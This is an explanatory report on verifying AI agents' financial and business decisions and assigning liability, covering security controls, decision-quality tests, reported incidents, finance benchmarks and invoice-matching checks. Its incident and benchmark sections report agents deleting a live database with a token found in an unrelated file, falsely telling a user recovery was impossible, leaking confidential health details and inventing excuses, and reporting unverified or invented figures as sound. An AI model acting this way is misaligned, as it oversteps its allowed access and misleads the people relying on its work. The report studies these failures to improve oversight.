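# Checking whether AI agents' business and financial decisions are right, and who is liable when they are wrong

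## What makes an AI agent's decision right, and what can security controls not tell you?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and carries them out through tools, such as by paying an invoice or changing a price. Definitions vary, but *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists what most of them share: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. A language model usually does the planning, and ordinary code (the tools) carries out the actions. Earlier generative AI mostly produced text or images for a person to act on. An agent takes the action itself, so its mistakes can affect a bank account or a customer before anyone has seen them.

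Businesses have adopted agents quickly but unevenly. In a 2025 PwC survey of 300 senior executives, cited in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, 79% said their companies were adopting agents, but only 17% reported full adoption across almost all workflows and functions.

Much of the effort to make agents safe for business and financial work has gone into security measures, such as keeping attackers out, protecting credentials and limiting what an agent can access. An agent can comply with all of these controls and still make a wrong decision. Suppose a wholesaler lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice. The wholesaler is the agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for. A supplier bills €4,800 for 100 units at €48 each, but only 90 arrived. The agent, logged in with valid credentials, pays the full €4,800, which is €480 too much, and the books show a settled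 invoice. This is a silent error, a wrong result that raises no alarm because the task appears to have gone normally.

### Who is acting, whether it may, and whether it should

Authentication establishes who is acting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device", often as a condition of access. Authorisation establishes whether that party is allowed to take a given action. One definition in NIST's *authorization* entry is the process of verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity".

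The wholesaler's agent passes both controls. Its credential is genuine, the supplier is on the approved list, and the €4,800 payment is under the €5,000 limit. These controls are useful because the payment log identifies one agent with one owner, and the limit caps the loss from any single payment at €5,000. But neither control checks how many boxes were delivered. To judge whether the payment was correct, someone has to look at the delivery, the contract and the wholesaler's instructions.

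Several recent papers argue that an authorised actor may still produce an action that should not proceed. *Right-to-Act* (2026) makes the point in general terms, and *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund below that amount passes the access check, but the check cannot show whether it needed a manager's approval or the customer's prior consent. The paper proposes a layer between permission and execution that compares each proposed action with the agent's permissions, with rules the owner has written and signed, and with a description of what the action will do on the receiving system. The layer then applies the strictest of the three verdicts.

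That layer would have stopped the €4,800 payment only if the wholesaler had written a rule about short deliveries and fed the warehouse's count into the check. Such a layer enforces rules reliably, but somebody still has to supply the right rule and the correct number.

NIST's own project on agents is limited to identity and permission. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding draft, proposes applying existing identity standards to how firms identify agents, grant them permissions, tie them to the people they act for and log what they do. It also asks for views on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Its closest question to correctness is how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,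 the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, the centre was still collecting comments in November 2026. NIST's follow-up post, *Back to the Future*, explains that identity controls are useful because, when staff lend an agent their own login, nobody can later be sure who made a transaction. Such controls could help a wholesaler trace a missing €480, but it would still need some other way to find out that the money was missing.

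Security controls can also work as intended and leave the principal worse off, because blocking an action can be the wrong decision. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a personal assistant agent with permission to pay a holding deposit on a flat and send the required documents. After it pays, the letting agency's agent demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the overreach, and the process halts. The tenant's data stay private, but the tenant loses the deposit. A person in the same position could have argued with the agency or decided that the flat was worth the intrusion.

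### Four tests of a right decision

A correct decision rests on true facts, applies the right rule, follows what the principal asked for and is reasonable on the information available.

The most obvious requirement is that the agent has the facts right. If it has the wrong delivered quantity or customer balance, it can reason flawlessly and still send the wrong amount.

The rule may be a contract term, a company policy, a price list or a statute, and it determines which facts matter. If the wholesaler's contract lets it pay only for goods received, it owes 90 × €48 = €4,320. If the contract instead requires it to pay invoices in full and claim shortages back as credit, the right amount to send is €4,800, even though only 90 units are in the warehouse.

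Fidelity to the principal is harder to check. Bhatia and Neuman distinguish whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user actually wanted. A system can predict that a payment will stay within budget and confirm afterwards that it did. It cannot do the same for intent, because it cannot inspect what the user had in mind, and later feedback is a noisy substitute that depends on how things turned out. They therefore object to calling any check on intent "verified". Their example is Verifiable Intent, an open standard from Mastercard and Google that cryptographically binds the amount, merchant and time window of an agent's purchase. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, with no claim that cryptography enforces them. Bhatia and Neuman worry that the name will lead auditors to think it does. They want systems to report a pass or fail on the rules and, separately,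 an estimate of fidelity that is explicitly uncertain.

They argue that an estimate nobody can validate is still useful because it at least makes the uncertainty visible to the user. That seems right for an instruction like "keep us well stocked before Christmas". Such an estimate matters less for much routine purchasing, where a purchase order already records what the principal wanted, including the quantity and price.

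Judgment covers what facts, rules and instructions leave open, such as how much stock to order, or whether to act now or wait for a missing document. An agent shows poor judgment when it takes an irreversible step where a reversible one would have served, which is one of the failures that Kaul and colleagues list. A judgment is right if it was reasonable given the information the agent had or could easily have got.

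A decision has to pass all four tests. *Right-to-Act* proves that a scoring system which lets strengths offset weaknesses cannot guarantee that every required condition holds. For example, if a system scores each test from 0 to 1 and approves any decision that averages above 0.7, it will approve a payment that scores 1 on rule, fidelity and judgment but 0 on facts, because the average is 0.75.

The wholesaler's payment fails on facts because the agent paid for 100 units when only 90 had arrived. Whether it also fails on judgment depends on what the agent could see. If the warehouse had recorded 90 and the agent paid without opening the record, its judgment was poor. If a warehouse clerk had typed 100 by mistake, the wholesaler is still €480 short, but the agent did about as well as anyone could have expected.

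### Why the outcome does not settle it

Businesses often have to make decisions before they know all the facts. Suppose the purchasing agent can buy extra stock that will earn €1,000 with probability 0.8 and lose €1,500 with probability 0.2. The expected gain is 0.8 × €1,000 − 0.2 × €1,500 = €500, so buying is sensible for a firm that can absorb the loss, even though the purchase will lose money one time in five. Conversely, an agent that never compares invoices with deliveries will look faultless as long as suppliers ship complete orders.

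Decision analysts regard this as elementary. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that "a decision is therefore a bet", to be judged on the stakes and the odds. Other people find this hard to do. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things both times. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70 points. Further experiments with monetary gambles also showed the bias.

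The result came from only twenty students, but it has held up in a larger study. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the decision differed by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on the ending, and the gap was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count. A manager reviewing an agent's work should therefore expect to judge it too harshly after a loss and too leniently after a lucky run.

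Outcomes are still some evidence of whether a decision was good, and Baron and Hershey accept two uses of them. A bad result reasonably suggests faulty thinking when a reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, and the results of a series of similar decisions can correct mistaken beliefs about the odds. *Defining Decision Quality*, a teaching text from the Decision Education Foundation, makes the related point that better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. For agents, repeated decisions are the more useful evidence, because the wholesaler can learn much more from an error rate over a thousand invoices than from a single overpayment. A reviewer also has less need to guess what an agent knew if the firm has kept the records the agent saw. The agent's own written reasoning is a weaker guide because, as IMDA warns, it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

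### The parties

Even one invoice involves many companies. The table adapts IMDA's working list of who controls what and applies IMDA's list of possible errors to the wholesaler's payment.

| Party | Who it is | What it controls | How it could contribute to the overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the underlying AI model | Training data, safety testing, built-in limits | The model misreads a delivery note |
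| Tool provider | Supplies the tools that the agent calls, such as a link to the warehouse database | The tool's code, access and availability | The link returns an out-of-date count |
| System provider | Builds the agent product on a model and supplies it | Instructions, order of steps, choice of tools, approval features | The product has no step for comparing invoice and delivery |
| Deployer | The wholesaler, which puts the agent to work | Permissions, choice of task, monitoring, human oversight | It never tests the agent on short deliveries |
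| User | The accounts clerk who gives the agent its tasks | Instructions, and approvals where the firm requires them | The clerk approves without looking |
| Third party | The supplier | Very little in the agent, but it sends the invoice | It bills for goods it did not ship |

IMDA treats these roles as archetypes, not strict legal definitions, and also distinguishes platform companies and firms that run the workflow software. One company can fill several roles. For example, a wholesaler that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer, and here the deployer is also the principal. The agent has no row because AI agents are not legal persons, as IMDA's working group agreed when discussing Singapore law, so any loss falls on a person or a company.

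### Five levels of autonomy

How much of the payment the clerk sees depends on the agent's autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

As an operator, the clerk runs the work and the agent helps on request, perhaps by filling in a payment form. As a collaborator, the clerk divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it at any time. As a consultant, the clerk lets the agent lead, comments on its plan and asks for changes, but may have no direct way to take over. As an approver, the clerk hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. As an observer, the clerk can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

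Autonomy in this sense is a design choice and does not follow from ability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a less capable one run alone on a narrow task. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent which must seek approval for consequential actions may struggle to recognise which actions are consequential. For example, if the wholesaler has decided that only payments above €5,000 are consequential, its agent will pay the €4,800 without the clerk seeing it, even if the clerk is the approver.

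They also give one level to a whole agent, which is probably too coarse for accounts work. ITPro describes an invoice workflow with three degrees of autonomy. The agent settles small variances within an agreed tolerance and sends unusual cases to a person with the supporting records, while changes to a supplier's bank details go through a separate check outside the agent's control.

### What a check is worth

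Each check costs money, and somebody must bear the loss from each error that gets through. Suppose 2 invoices in 100 overcharge by €480 and a check catches nine out of ten of them. The check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × €480 = €8.64 per invoice. An automatic comparison with the warehouse record costs a few cents, so it is worth having. A check that takes a clerk 15 minutes probably is not. The clerk may also catch fewer than nine out of ten. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

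The calculation also assumes that the wholesaler bears the whole loss. If the supplier reliably refunds overcharges, or the system provider has agreed to cover them, the same check saves the wholesaler less, so the wholesaler has less reason to pay for it. Bhatia and Neuman suspect a similar effect among developers, who may put less work into preventing an agent's mistakes if undoing them becomes cheap and dependable, though this is an untested hypothesis.

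So a firm should settle its checks and the question of liability together, rather than leave liability to its lawyers afterwards. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week and whose staff review the purchases at the end of the week. Such a company might negotiate a contractual right to reverse any purchase within a week. If it switches to monthly reviews to save staff time but keeps the same contract, most of the month's mistakes will be too old to reverse by the time staff review them.

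## What mistakes do agents make when nobody is attacking them?

The wholesaler's overpayment is an invented example, but companies have reported real mistakes by agents that had working credentials and were not under attack. Most of these reports come from someone with a stake in the story. They show what can go wrong but are little evidence of how often it does. The best available evidence of frequency comes from tests that count errors over many tasks.

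### Incidents in real businesses

An employee at a large US retailer used an AI agent to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the agent's instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours, and the retailer then faced thousands of service requests. At a US consumer electronics company, a marketing employee used AI to set and post prices. A mistake in the prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85% off for three hours. More than 700 customers ordered it before the company corrected the price, and its customer-service team spent weeks dealing with the aftermath.

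Both stories come from Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. Walter told them to Bloomberg, and Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* repeated them without naming the company in either story, so outsiders cannot check the figures. The stories are plausible, but Walter is their only source, and Teramind benefits if employers worry about what their staff do with AI.

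In both cases the first mistake was a person's bad instruction, which the agent may have followed exactly. A clerk given the same instruction could not have sent 18,000 emails in an afternoon, and might have asked why the shop was cancelling so many orders.

The best-documented incident is the deletion of a company's database in April 2026, because both the customer and its cloud host published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, hit a login credential mismatch during a routine task for PocketOS. The founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, said the agent decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. He said it found an access token in an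 unrelated file and sent the cloud host, Railway, a single command that wiped the live database in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

Railway confirmed the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to the whole account and that Railway's API carried out deletions immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Crane said the agent had also deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab wrote that they only looked unavailable, that Railway also keeps separate copies for disaster recovery, and that it had since restored all of the customer's data. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than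 the first headlines suggested, though the rental companies still had to deal with the disruption.

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, so this was partly a failure of access control. It was also a bad decision by the agent. When Crane questioned it afterwards, the agent said it had guessed that the command would affect only a test copy, and added "I didn't verify". Such explanations can be unreliable, but this one fits the command that Railway received. By the tests in the previous section, the agent had the facts wrong, deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, and showed poor judgment by taking a destructive step instead of asking first.

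In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin's startup, SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work. Lemkin later recovered the data by hand. That error could have done more harm than the deletion, because a less persistent customer might have believed the agent and given up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

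An agent's mistakes can also affect a business that never chose to use it. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes the case of Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery but not through Amazon. Around Christmas 2025, Burzio noticed a flurry of orders from odd email addresses. An experimental Amazon tool had copied the shop's listings and was buying from it on behalf of Amazon customers. Burzio welcomed the sales until people began complaining about mismatched listings.

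These accounts come from the parties themselves, whereas a Canadian tribunal established the facts when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. The accounts are also a skewed sample, because people notice a missing database within minutes but may never notice a €480 overpayment. A firm that does find such an overpayment has little reason to publish it. Errors that are hard to notice are probably much more common in business than these accounts suggest.

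### Error rates in financial work

Benchmarks give agents tasks whose right answers the researchers already know. The most detailed recent one for finance is MBABench-2.0, from October 2026, which Poeltl, Yen and colleagues describe in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks, which require an agent to build a complete spreadsheet model, such as a company valuation or a debt schedule, from only the inputs and instructions. The longest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The researchers tested about 20 agents, each combining one of eight AI models with a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps.

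To pass a task, an agent has to answer every numerical question correctly and meet most of 128 other criteria, such as whether a colleague could follow the formulas. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex tool, passed 16% of the tasks. The true pass rate is probably lower, because an AI model graded most of the quality criteria, and it missed 11% of the violations that human experts found in a sample of 12 workbooks.

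For payments and prices, the numbers matter more than the layout. When graded only on numbers, the top agent got everything right in 59% of the tasks that the researchers rated medium or harder, and in 45% of the hard ones. This standard is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole task, even in a task with 130 questions.

Poeltl and colleagues then looked at every attempt with a wrong number and sorted the attempts by cause.

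| Cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line sits unused |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Mistakes in building the model | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
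| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The 44% is a share of the wrong attempts only, and it averages over agents that fail in quite different ways. Among the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, which the researchers class as frontier agents, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the wrong attempts, and mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. Among the eight agents built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the shares were 52% and 47%. The frontier agents made far fewer building mistakes than the other eight, but they misread or misjudged at least as often.

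This makes the errors that remain in stronger agents' work more likely to go unnoticed. Building mistakes, such as a blank cell or a formula error, are often easy to see, but a misread question can produce an ordinary-looking number. In the task with 130 questions, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for the change in the balance, which was 26.4 million. A reviewer who looked only at the spreadsheet would have found nothing odd about the larger figure.

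The agents' own checks were little help. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, set a forecast equal to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Grok 4.6 built a summary flag that counted cells marked "FAIL" but ignored cells containing an error, so the flag could show "OK" while a check was broken. Dozens of workbooks from several agents had flags with this kind of fault.

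Poeltl and colleagues report no score for human modellers, so their results cannot show how agents compare with people. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026), an earlier benchmark of 25 financial modelling tasks, does include that comparison, though for older models. Experts graded ten of the tasks in detail. Human professionals scored 77.2% on average, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, scored 61.8%. The professionals took 18.3 hours per task, while both models took less than an hour. GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks.

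The average scores understate how far the models fell short of the professionals. Graders judged that one of the ten human spreadsheets would be quicker to rebuild from scratch than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. Both models often typed in fixed values where the spreadsheet needed formulas, and linked forecasts to the wrong periods. In several cases they inserted invented figures to make a balance sheet balance. An accountant using the usual test, whether the two sides agree, would have passed those sheets. The professionals built sound spreadsheets but sometimes made simplistic forecasts, for example by holding growth rates flat without giving a reason.

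The two models in the April test were frontier models at the time, and they often built spreadsheets badly. In October, building and delivery mistakes accounted for only 13% of frontier agents' wrong attempts. The two benchmarks used different tasks and grading, so comparing them does not establish a trend, but the difference is what one would expect if newer models had mostly learned to build spreadsheets but still struggled to work out what the client wanted.

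Better instructions should reduce these mistakes somewhat. For a master's dissertation, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) wrote 12 routine tasks for a wealth manager's assistant, each in a brief version and a detailed version that specified things such as file locations and formats. The agent generally did better with the detailed version. It struggled mainly with finding the right files and delivering the result in the right place, and less with the arithmetic. The study tested mainly one agent, using invented client data. Clear instructions don't prevent every mistake, since agents still misread tasks in MBABench-2.0 after its team had repeatedly revised them to remove ambiguity.

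A principal may give an agent a goal and almost no limits. The testing company Vals AI tried this with a simulated passenger who had missed the 28-day deadline to claim a £350 refund for a cancelled train. The passenger told the agent to "try everything possible" and refused to do anything herself. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes what six models did over up to 12 simulated weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 took details of a relative's illness from a confidential email, passed them to five organisations, and wrongly gave the illness as the reason for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses for why the passenger could not complete the bank's identity checks, including that she was abroad. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the local MP's office, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in the whole period.

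The Vals AI experiment shows how an agent can pursue exactly what its principal asked for and still make false statements in the principal's name. A business that tells an agent to recover every overdue debt, whatever it takes, should expect the same risk. The experiment does not support ranking the models, because Vals AI ran each one only once and Gemini identified the scenario as a test partway through.

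### How errors build up over long tasks

Many business tasks take dozens of small steps, and an agent that is very reliable at each step can still be unreliable overall. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The chance that it completes n steps without an error is then pⁿ. If p is 99%, about 60% of 50-step runs and 37% of 100-step runs contain no errors. For 90% of 50-step runs to contain no errors, p would have to be about 99.8%.

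The share of clean runs depends heavily on the assumptions. If the agent immediately catches and repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of steps leave an error behind, and the share of clean 50-step runs rises from 60% to 78%. The share also rises if tasks vary in difficulty. If the agent makes no errors on the easier half of tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, the average error rate is still 1%, but about 68% of runs are clean because the errors are concentrated in fewer of them.

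A study of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems gives some idea of how realistic the simple model is. For each run, Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, November 2026) identified the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure and traced what happened to it afterwards.

An agent's later errors often follow from an earlier one, so they aren't independent. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept their mistaken belief or plan and reused it in later steps. In one example from Wang and colleagues, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to get the location of some files from a colleague called Alex Turner. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Counting those turns as 81 independent errors would make no sense,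 because they all resulted from one early mistake.

The timing does not fit well either. With a 1% error rate per step, the first error in a failed 50-step run would typically come around step 22, or 44% of the way through, and closer to the middle in shorter runs. In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could measure it, the fatal mistake came at a median of 18% of the way through. Perhaps early steps are riskier because that is when an agent forms its plan. But a constant error rate of about 7% per step would also put the median at 18%, and would leave only about one 50-step run in 40 free of error. Failed runs may also grow longer as agents repeat themselves, which makes the original mistake look earlier. Data from failed runs alone cannot show which explanation is right.

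In 68 of the 95 runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but they acted on this evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused it, and no response completely removed the mistake.

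Even in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents sometimes repaired one error before a different one ruined the result. The sample included only failed runs, so it left out any run in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job. The "no recovery" assumption therefore fits failed runs reasonably well but is too pessimistic for runs in general.

The study has other weaknesses. Claude, an AI model, did the classification, and the researchers had not yet checked its work against a full human annotation. In 59% of the 88 runs, the step it chose as the original mistake was within one step of an earlier human label, although the two labels do not mean quite the same thing. The runs also come from collections published in 2025, so they predate the models in MBABench-2.0, and they mostly involve answering questions and writing software. Some failures were not caused by the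 agents. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the original collection, a content filter stopped the system, and in 25 of those the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A firm that uses agents would need to watch for this too, because the output looks like finished work.

Running a shop also involves a series of simple decisions, and a forgotten order can affect everything the agent does afterwards. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson that Wang and colleagues cite, AI models ran a vending-machine business. Every model had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop.

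### From test scores to a firm's own error rate

None of these figures gives the error rate that a wholesaler should expect from its invoice agent. MBABench-2.0 deliberately includes many difficult tasks, and about half of them would challenge a skilled modeller. A firm's accounts department does a lot of routine work, and agents probably fail at it much less often. But real instructions are vaguer and real records messier than a benchmark's, which would raise the failure rate. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their work cannot provide a failure rate.

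Each score also applies to a particular model in a particular harness. The same model passed very different shares of the MBABench-2.0 tasks depending on the product it ran in, though its numerical accuracy varied much less. The FrontierFinance results are for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a firm that has since moved to a newer model can learn little from them about its current error rate.

Benchmarks also count each task once, but in a business one mistake can affect many transactions, as with the retailer's 18,000 false messages. Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 10 of 1,000 invoices wrong in a month. If the ten mistakes are unrelated, the next month will probably look similar. If the agent has misread one supplier's contract, it will get every affected invoice from that supplier wrong until somebody notices, and one correction will then fix them all.

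The wholesaler can get a better estimate by checking a random sample of its own invoices. If the true error rate were 1% and errors were independent, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So if the wholesaler checks 300 invoices and finds no errors, it has fairly good grounds to believe the rate is below 1%. It would have to repeat the check after changing the model or the instructions, and the checker needs a reliable way to establish the right amount for each invoice.

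## Which decisions can be checked against records and rules?

Ordinary code can usually work out the right amount to pay on a supplier's invoice from documents that the agent did not write. A wholesaler, for example, has its own order and warehouse count, so the code doesn't need to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

That account can be wrong even when the underlying work is sound. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses, and asked for ledger entries and a final balance sheet. They then ran each model's entries through their own ledger program. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the correct balance sheet 47% of the time, but the balance sheet it reported was correct only 7% of the time. For four of the six models, the gap between these two rates was 26 to 41 percentage points.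 Newer models than those tested probably add up more reliably, but recomputing a total takes so little work that a firm has no good reason to take it on trust.

### Matching invoices with orders and deliveries

The standard check on a supplier's bill is the three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. *Blockchain Based Accounts Payable Platform for Goods Trade* (2021) writes it as three inequalities. Applied to the wholesaler's payment, they give:

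| Condition | Figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity on the invoice ≤ quantity on the order | 100 ≤ 100 | Pass |
| Price on the invoice ≤ price on the order | €48 ≤ €48 | Pass |
| Quantity on the invoice ≤ quantity delivered | 100 ≤ 90 | Fail |

A firm that compares only the invoice and the order (a two-way match) would pay the full €4,800. The delivery record shows that only 90 units arrived, so the correct payment is 90 × €48 = €4,320. Some firms add a fourth document, the inspection record. If the warehouse had rejected 5 of the 90 units as damaged, the wholesaler would owe 85 × €48 = €4,080.

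These amounts apply if the wholesaler pays only for goods it accepts. If its contract requires full payment first, the wholesaler can still use the match to work out how much to claim back.

Matching each invoice separately can miss overbilling. Suppose the supplier delivers all 100 units and then sends two invoices for 60 units each. Both invoices pass, because 60 is less than 100, and the wholesaler pays for 20 units too many. The code therefore has to add up everything the supplier has billed against the order.

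Suppliers also sometimes send the same invoice twice, perhaps by email and then through a portal, with a slightly different reference number. An exact comparison would miss the second copy. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an accounts-payable agent that looks for near matches across several fields instead. Near matching can mistake genuine invoices for duplicates, though. A wholesaler that buys the same 100 units every month will receive invoices that differ only in date and number. Linking every payment to a particular delivery resolves most of these cases, because the wholesaler should pay for each delivered unit only once.

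Other checks go beyond the single invoice. Under a date cut-off rule, a delivery made on 30 December is recorded in December's accounts even if the bill arrives in January. Reconciliation compares two sets of records, such as the supplier's monthly statement and the wholesaler's ledger, and can reveal an invoice that the agent never entered. A spending limit caps the loss on a payment but doesn't test whether the amount is right.

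Code can also inspect the business system after an agent has finished. *Anchor* (2026), a paper on testing agents, includes checks that each invoice belongs to the same customer as its order, that rejected orders have no invoices, and that the agent did not change neighbouring records. People can easily forget the last check because they tend to look only at the records they asked the agent to change.

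### What auditors test

Auditors have organised their work around similar questions for a long time. When a company records a transaction, it implicitly asserts several things about it, and the auditor looks for evidence on each. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reproduces the list from the international auditing standard ISA 315, and Corporate Finance Institute's *assertions in auditing* gives short definitions of the five assertions about transactions. The wholesaler could test them like this:

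| Assertion | What the auditor asks | A check the wholesaler could run |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did the transaction really happen? | Find the delivery behind each invoice, and look for duplicates |
| Completeness | Do the books include every transaction they should? | Reconcile the supplier's statement with the ledger |
| Accuracy | Are the quantities, prices and calculations right? | Run the three-way match |
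| Cut-off | Is the transaction in the right period? | Compare the delivery date with the end of the period |
| Classification | Is it in the right account? | Compare the account code with the type of goods |

The US standard groups them a little differently. For example, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which auditors of US-listed companies must follow, puts occurrence and the existence of assets in one category.

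The list helps find gaps in a firm's checks. For example, a wholesaler with an excellent three-way match may have no test for completeness. The match begins with an invoice, so it cannot find a missing one.

### How FinVerify works

Decisions about invoices are fairly easy to check because the wholesaler knows which documents belong together. It is harder to check an agent that uses company accounts to report, for example, how fast a division grew, because the checker first has to establish which figures the agent used and which it should have used.

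In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 357 recorded runs in which agents had answered questions about company finances. They sorted the 190 wrong answers by their earliest cause.

| Category | Errors | Share of 190 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity: missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% | Reading the wrong Walmart table, which turned a 65.6% rise in foreign income into an 8.9% fall |
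| Financial-model fidelity: wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% | Calling 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations the majority |
| Comparability: figures on different bases | 8 | 4.2% | Dividing the revenue of one Caterpillar segment by the wrong company total |
| Temporal integrity: wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% | Comparing Walmart's 2025 figure with Tesla's 2024 figure |
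| Accounting integrity: errors of arithmetic or sign | 2 | 1.1% | Calculating a change of −$6 million and reporting an increase |

A single call to an AI model assigned each label, and no person validated them, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The categories also overlap. An agent may open the wrong table because it misread the question, and MBABench-2.0 might have counted that as a misreading. Still, only two of the 190 errors were labeled as arithmetic errors. Even if the labels are quite inaccurate, rerunning an agent's sums would probably catch few of its mistakes.

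In response, Guan and colleagues built FinVerify, which divides the work between an AI model and fixed code. In their worked example, an answer gives Texas Instruments' total current assets for 2025 as $8,946 million.

The AI model first extracts what the checks will need: the quantity the question asked for, the calculation, and every figure used, with its period, unit and company. It must also supply a verbatim quote from the evidence for each figure. Code then searches the evidence for each quote and discards any that is missing or does not contain the number. In the example, the model reconstructs the answer as 3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946, and all four figures are genuine.

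Fixed rules then determine which checks each claim needs, so the model cannot skip any. For example, every numerical claim needs a source check. A claim that involves a calculation also needs an accounting check, and a claim with a stated cut-off date needs a check that its sources were public by that date.

Ordinary code runs the checks. The Texas Instruments answer passes on source, dates and comparability, and its addition is correct, but it leaves out $4,804 million of inventories. Code can catch the omission because US companies file their accounts with machine-readable tags, in a format called XBRL, and often declare which items make up each total. Texas Instruments' formula has five items, including inventories, and the correct total is $13,750 million.

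FinVerify accepts a claim only if it passes every applicable check. It rejects the claim if any check proves a violation, as happens here. If no check proves a violation but at least one lacks the evidence it needs, FinVerify abstains, neither accepting nor rejecting the claim. A missing quote leads to abstention because it does not prove that the number is wrong. A strong result on one check cannot make up for a weak result on another, which avoids the problem with averaged scores described earlier.

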